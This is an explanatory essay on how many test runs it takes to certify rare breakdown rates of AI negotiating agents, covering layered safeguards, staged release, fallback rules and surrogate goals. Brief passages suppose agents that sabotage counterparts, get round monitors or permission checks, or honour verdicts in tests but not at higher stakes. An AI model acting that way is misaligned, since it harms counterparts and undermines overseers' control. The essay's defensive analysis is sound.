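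A tester can check a limit above zero only if it is at least about 3/N, where N is the number of independent runs the tester can do. The result also depends on the mix of scenarios tested. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test with nine cats for every dog and 86% on one with nine dogs for every cat. The same applies to an agent that breaks down in 1 in 1,000 negotiations with a one-minute deadline and 1 in 100,000 of the others. Its overall rate is about 1 in 9,200 if a tenth of the scenarios have the deadline, and about 1 in 50,000 if a hundredth do. The agent would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 only on the second mix, so the limit has to specify the mix it applies to.

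Kaur makes the stronger claim that a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless some assumption links the two. Failures may occur in situations that are common in deployment but almost absent from the test.

Comparing two agents can take more runs than checking one against a limit. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,679 runs of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, while 299 runs without a failure are enough to show that one system's rate is below 1%. Even a clear difference may not show that the better agent is acceptable, because an agent that fails half as often as a very unreliable one can still fail too often.

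### Ten million negotiations a year

Suppose a company expects its agent to complete 10 million negotiations a year and wants at most a 5% chance of any breakdown over the year. If the negotiations are independent, the breakdown rate can be no higher than about 5.1 in a billion. Under the zero-failure rule, the company would need about 584 million test negotiations without a breakdown, or 58 years' worth, to show that the agent meets this limit. If it accepted a 50% chance of a breakdown each year, it would still need about 43 million such negotiations.

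The cost depends on how long and complicated each run is. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 7,605 test runs of fairly simple agents for $227, about 3 cents each. At that price, 584 million runs would cost about $17 million, which a large company could afford. It puts complex runs of leading models at $5 to $15 each, which would bring the total to between $3 billion and $9 billion.

Even with unlimited money, the company would need scenarios that match real negotiations extremely closely. Suppose a type of dispute arises once in 100 million negotiations and always ends in breakdown. That dispute alone would make the breakdown rate twice the limit. The company would see it about once every ten years, so the people writing the scenarios have probably never seen one. If the scenarios leave it out, every simulated negotiation could end in agreement even though the real breakdown rate exceeds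 the limit.

### Putting a price on breakdown

A company could drop the limit and use a weighted objective instead. Suppose it can replace a cautious agent that never breaks down with a better bargainer that gains 1 more unit per encounter. If each breakdown costs 10,000 units and the new agent's breakdown rate is b, the average benefit of switching is

1 − 10,000 · b.

The switch is worthwhile only if b is below 1 in 10,000, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Verifying a hard limit of 1 in 10,000 would require the same test.

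Less testing is needed when breakdowns do less harm. The last column of the table below gives the range of average benefits that are still possible after 3,000 runs without a breakdown.

| Cost of a breakdown | Break-even rate | Clean runs needed | Benefit per encounter after 3,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 0.99 to 1 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.90 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 0 to 1 |
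| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | −9 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | −997 to 1 |

When a breakdown costs 100 units, it hardly matters whether the rate is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 200,000. Treating breakdowns as a cost is probably right for most lost sales, and it avoids rejecting a very profitable agent because its rate is slightly over a limit.

When a breakdown causes a loss of a million units, the same 3,000 runs are consistent with either a small gain or an enormous loss. Yet a company that enters the observed breakdown rate of zero into the formula gets a score of 1 in every row of the table. The weighted score then hides the uncertainty about the true breakdown rate, which a hard limit would have exposed. Reporting the whole range of possible scores instead of a single score would fix this.

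A company that cares only about the average outcome can act on less than 95% confidence. If it initially considers every breakdown rate equally likely, its expected rate after n clean runs is 1/(n + 2), so about 10,000 clean runs justify the switch when a breakdown costs 10,000. But it needs fewer runs than 95% confidence would require partly because of that starting belief.

Choosing a limit also means judging how bad a breakdown would be. If each encounter gains 1 unit, the limit of 5.1 in a billion is the break-even rate for a breakdown that loses about 195 million units. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that a public authority should decide the acceptable failure rate before anyone tests the system. With a weighted objective, the developer may make that decision privately when it chooses how large a loss to assign to a breakdown.

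### Limits that tests can reach

Levy and Perl point out that the major AI regulations require risk to be acceptable but don't define what level qualifies. In their proposal, the authority publishes a maximum failure rate and the conditions it covers, and a system then passes or fails a statistical test against that rate. Fixing the rate in advance stops a developer from choosing a standard that its product already meets. Anyone can also repeat the test against the same rate and challenge the certificate.

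A limit low enough to be safe may be too low to verify by testing. Many testers can verify a limit of 1 in 10,000, but at 10 million negotiations a year, that limit allows 1,000 breakdowns. That may be acceptable for deadlocks, but surely not for sabotage.

The method Levy and Perl recommend also doesn't transfer easily to bargaining. It makes small random changes to an input, records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer after each change, and fits a bell curve to those values to estimate how often the confidence would be high enough to cause an error. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell curve doesn't always fit. The method deliberately leaves out hostile attacks, but a negotiating counterpart may choose its moves to cause trouble. A negotiation also rarely has one wrong answer for which a tester could record the model's confidence.

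### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay adds an "inconclusive" verdict, so a test doesn't have to count insufficient evidence as a pass or a fail. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. In one example, the required success rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200.

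If the breakdown limit is 1 in 1,000 and an agent is tested in 2,995 runs, then under exact one-sided 95% bounds it passes with no breakdowns, fails with seven or more, and gets an inconclusive result with one to six. An agent whose true rate is half the limit passes 22% of the time, fails less than 0.1% of the time, and gets an inconclusive result 78% of the time. If the only verdicts were pass and fail, those inconclusive results would count as failures, even though the evidence against the agent is weak.

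But a test that usually returns "inconclusive" may be of little use to someone who has to decide. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* gives an extreme case.

That 2026 paper aimed for a test that would give false assurance at most 5% of the time and certify at least 80% of the clean cases. The test certified nothing, so it never gave false assurance but missed the 80% target.

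Someone also has to decide what happens after an inconclusive result. Putting the agent into use anyway treats the result as a pass, and keeping it out treats the result as a fail. The tester can collect more runs instead, but has to plan for this in advance to keep the error rate at 5%. Bhardwaj reports that stopping as soon as the evidence was decisive reduced the number of runs by 78% in ordinary agent tests. Stopping early can't shorten a clean pass here, because that takes at least 2,995 clean runs.

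### Combining evidence through assumptions

Assumptions can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a threat is carried out only if the agent attempts it, a monitor misses the attempt and a permission check fails to block it. The company from the earlier example can test each stage separately, starting from prepared situations. Under the method of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, 579 clean tests of each stage, or 1,737 in all, are enough to show that the combined rate is below 5.1 in a billion. So few tests are enough because the combined rate could exceed that limit only if all three stages had fairly high failure rates, and three clean records would then be unlikely.

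The method needs fewer than 584 million runs almost entirely because it relies on untested assumptions, including that a failure at one stage never makes the next more likely to fail. If one negotiation in 100 million contains a message that confuses the agent, the monitor and the permission check at once, the true failure rate is already about twice the limit.

Stating the assumptions still helps, because other people can then look for exceptions. An engineer might notice that the monitor and the agent run on the same model, or that the agent can reach the payment system without the permission check. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also let an evaluator return "unresolved" when the evidence doesn't support a certificate, so nobody has to rely on a doubtful assumption to reach a verdict.

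### Releasing in stages

A company can start with a few thousand low-value negotiations and expand only while it observes no failures. The evidence then comes from real counterparts, and an early failure affects fewer people. This may be the most practical approach for failures that cause limited damage and that the company can detect quickly.

Expanding in stages doesn't make a first breakdown unlikely, though. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who had no prior opinion and has seen 30,000 clean runs, would give the agent only a 0.3% chance of completing the next 10 million negotiations without a breakdown. If the company divided the expansion into about 113 stages, each with a 95% chance of staying clean, the chance of getting through all of them without a breakdown would still be 0.3%.

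Staged release relies on stopping the agents after a breakdown, so it is poorly suited to a hard constraint on severe outcomes. The first breakdown could be the one the constraint was meant to prevent. If copies of the agent respond alike, the same breakdown could also happen in many places before anyone stops them.

### A fixed fallback

Changing the rules of the exchange can guarantee some properties without sampling. In the driving experiment in *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), a fixed formula divides the road if the agents can't agree. The formula ignores the final bids, so neither side can improve its fallback share by making a more extreme demand at the end.

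A few lines of code can apply this rule, and a programmer can check them completely. "Every negotiation ends with a division of the road" is then a hard constraint that holds however stubborn the agents are.

These forced settlements still count as breakdowns, so the fallback only reduces the losses. Each side keeps about two thirds of the value of its share, whereas it might get nothing if talks collapsed.

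Avoiding the fallback doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Two fair-minded agents with traffic knowledge agreed in 99.26% of trials, but only 72.59% of trials met the study's standard for using nearly all of the road, because the agents sometimes left part of it unclaimed. Two aggressive agents with the same knowledge agreed in only 43 of 135 trials, but 42 of those agreements met the standard.

A fallback can also make agreement less likely. A side that can expect 70% of the road after five rounds can get about 46% of the full value by waiting, so it has no reason to accept less than 46% in the first round. A fallback is even harder to design for a sale. If a rule sets the price at 70 and the seller's private limit is 75, the seller loses money, but letting the seller refuse makes deadlock possible again.

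The guarantee also covers only what happens within the protocol. The code can assign 40% of the road to one group of vehicles, but it can't make them stay there. An agent with access to other tools could ignore the result, sabotage its counterpart or start a dispute elsewhere. The owner would need to remove that access or test how often the agent misuses it, and testing would again require estimating a rare failure rate.

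### Making failure less costly

Some agreements make a breakdown less harmful without changing what either side demands. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were.

Going to court cost the buyer and seller from the first section 15 each, which left both with a loss whatever the verdict. Suppose they instead agree to accept the verdict of a simulated trial that costs each of them 1 and gives the same verdict as the court would. Each then loses 1 if the case is dismissed and gains 9 if the simulated court orders a sale. Either way, each is 14 better off than in court, and they don't need to agree on a fair price first.

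*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which the parties play a "token" version of their dispute. In its example, a payoff of v in the original dispute becomes 0.6v + 2, which is higher whenever v is below 5. The parties can check afterwards whether everyone kept the agreement, so a court or the threat of a bad reputation could enforce it.

Under a weighted objective, making failures less harmful also reduces the testing needed. In the earlier example, reducing the loss from a breakdown from 10,000 to 100 cuts the number of clean runs needed from about 30,000 to 299. But the company also has to know how often the agents would honour the simulated verdict. If both sides honoured it in all 299 staged disputes, at most 1% of breakdowns would still lead to the loss of 10,000. The average loss per breakdown is then no more than about 199, and the company needs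 595 clean runs. The two tests together take about 900 runs and give at least 90% confidence overall. The weakness of this approach is that agents may honour a verdict in a test but ignore it when the stakes are higher.

A surrogate goal is another kind of safe Pareto improvement, for dealing with threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob can have his agent care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, his business is unharmed.

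Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build a surrogate goal into language models from 2023 and 2024, using 101 threat scenarios. Telling a model about the goal worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better. The model first checks whether the message contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as the equivalent ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. Direct training matched responses about as well but had more side effects. In situations that involved burning money but no threat, the trained models changed their behaviour by about 9%, compared with 1% to 5% for the three-step method.

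These tests measured average behaviour, with 20 samples per scenario. An agent that treated the two kinds of threat differently once in 1,000 cases would have looked the same as one that never did. The scenarios were also simple, since every threat had an obvious equivalent and the agent could only give in or refuse. Alice must also believe that Bob's agent has the surrogate goal, or she has no reason to change her threat.

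Some parties may not want to adopt a safe Pareto improvement, even though everyone gains if all of them adopt the same one. DiGiovanni warns that making conflict less damaging could encourage harder bargaining. A seller who risks losing 1 instead of 15 may hold out for a higher price, so the buyer might do worse by taking part. The buyer could agree on the condition that the seller's demands stay the same as they would have been without the buyer's participation, but this requires verifying what the seller would have done in a situation that never arose. The parties could also insist on different improvements and have to bargain over those.

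In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) find conditions under which each agent prefers to take part in a safe Pareto improvement and ends up no worse off than if it had given in completely to the other side's demands. These conditions include precise verification of one another's commitments and a belief that the other side won't respond by bargaining harder. In a later agenda, DiGiovanni says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

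### Using a limit that nobody can verify

Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours is useful even though testing can't confirm it. Engineers use it to decide how carefully to develop each part of the aircraft, and the software standard requires them to document and trace the whole process. Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under that standard.

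A limit of 5.1 in a billion could guide the design of a bargaining agent in the same way. Training the agent to behave well can't be the only protection, because no feasible test would show that the training had met the limit. Three independent safeguards would meet it if each failed no more than about once in 580 attempts, a rate that testers can check. The designers can then concentrate on keeping the safeguards independent, for example by using different models and giving the agent no way around them. They might also remove the agent's ability to carry out threats.

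Testing can also quickly show that a design fails to meet the limit. If one breakdown occurs in 30,000 runs, the true rate is above about 1 in 585,000 with 95% confidence, more than 300 times the limit. If no breakdown occurs, the same 30,000 runs show only that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000, at the same confidence.

That difference is the main reason not to call such a limit a pass mark. An agent that "passed" after 30,000 clean runs could have a breakdown rate almost 20,000 times higher than its certificate suggested. Customers might give it more authority as a result, and developers would have little reason to pay for better evidence. For failures too rare to test, Kaur recommends that developers say openly that clean results can't certify the system and identify the other evidence they are relying on. For the company with 10 million negotiations a year, an accurate statement would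 give the design target of 5.1 in a billion, the tested limit of 1 in 10,000, and the assumptions about its safeguards that are supposed to account for the difference.
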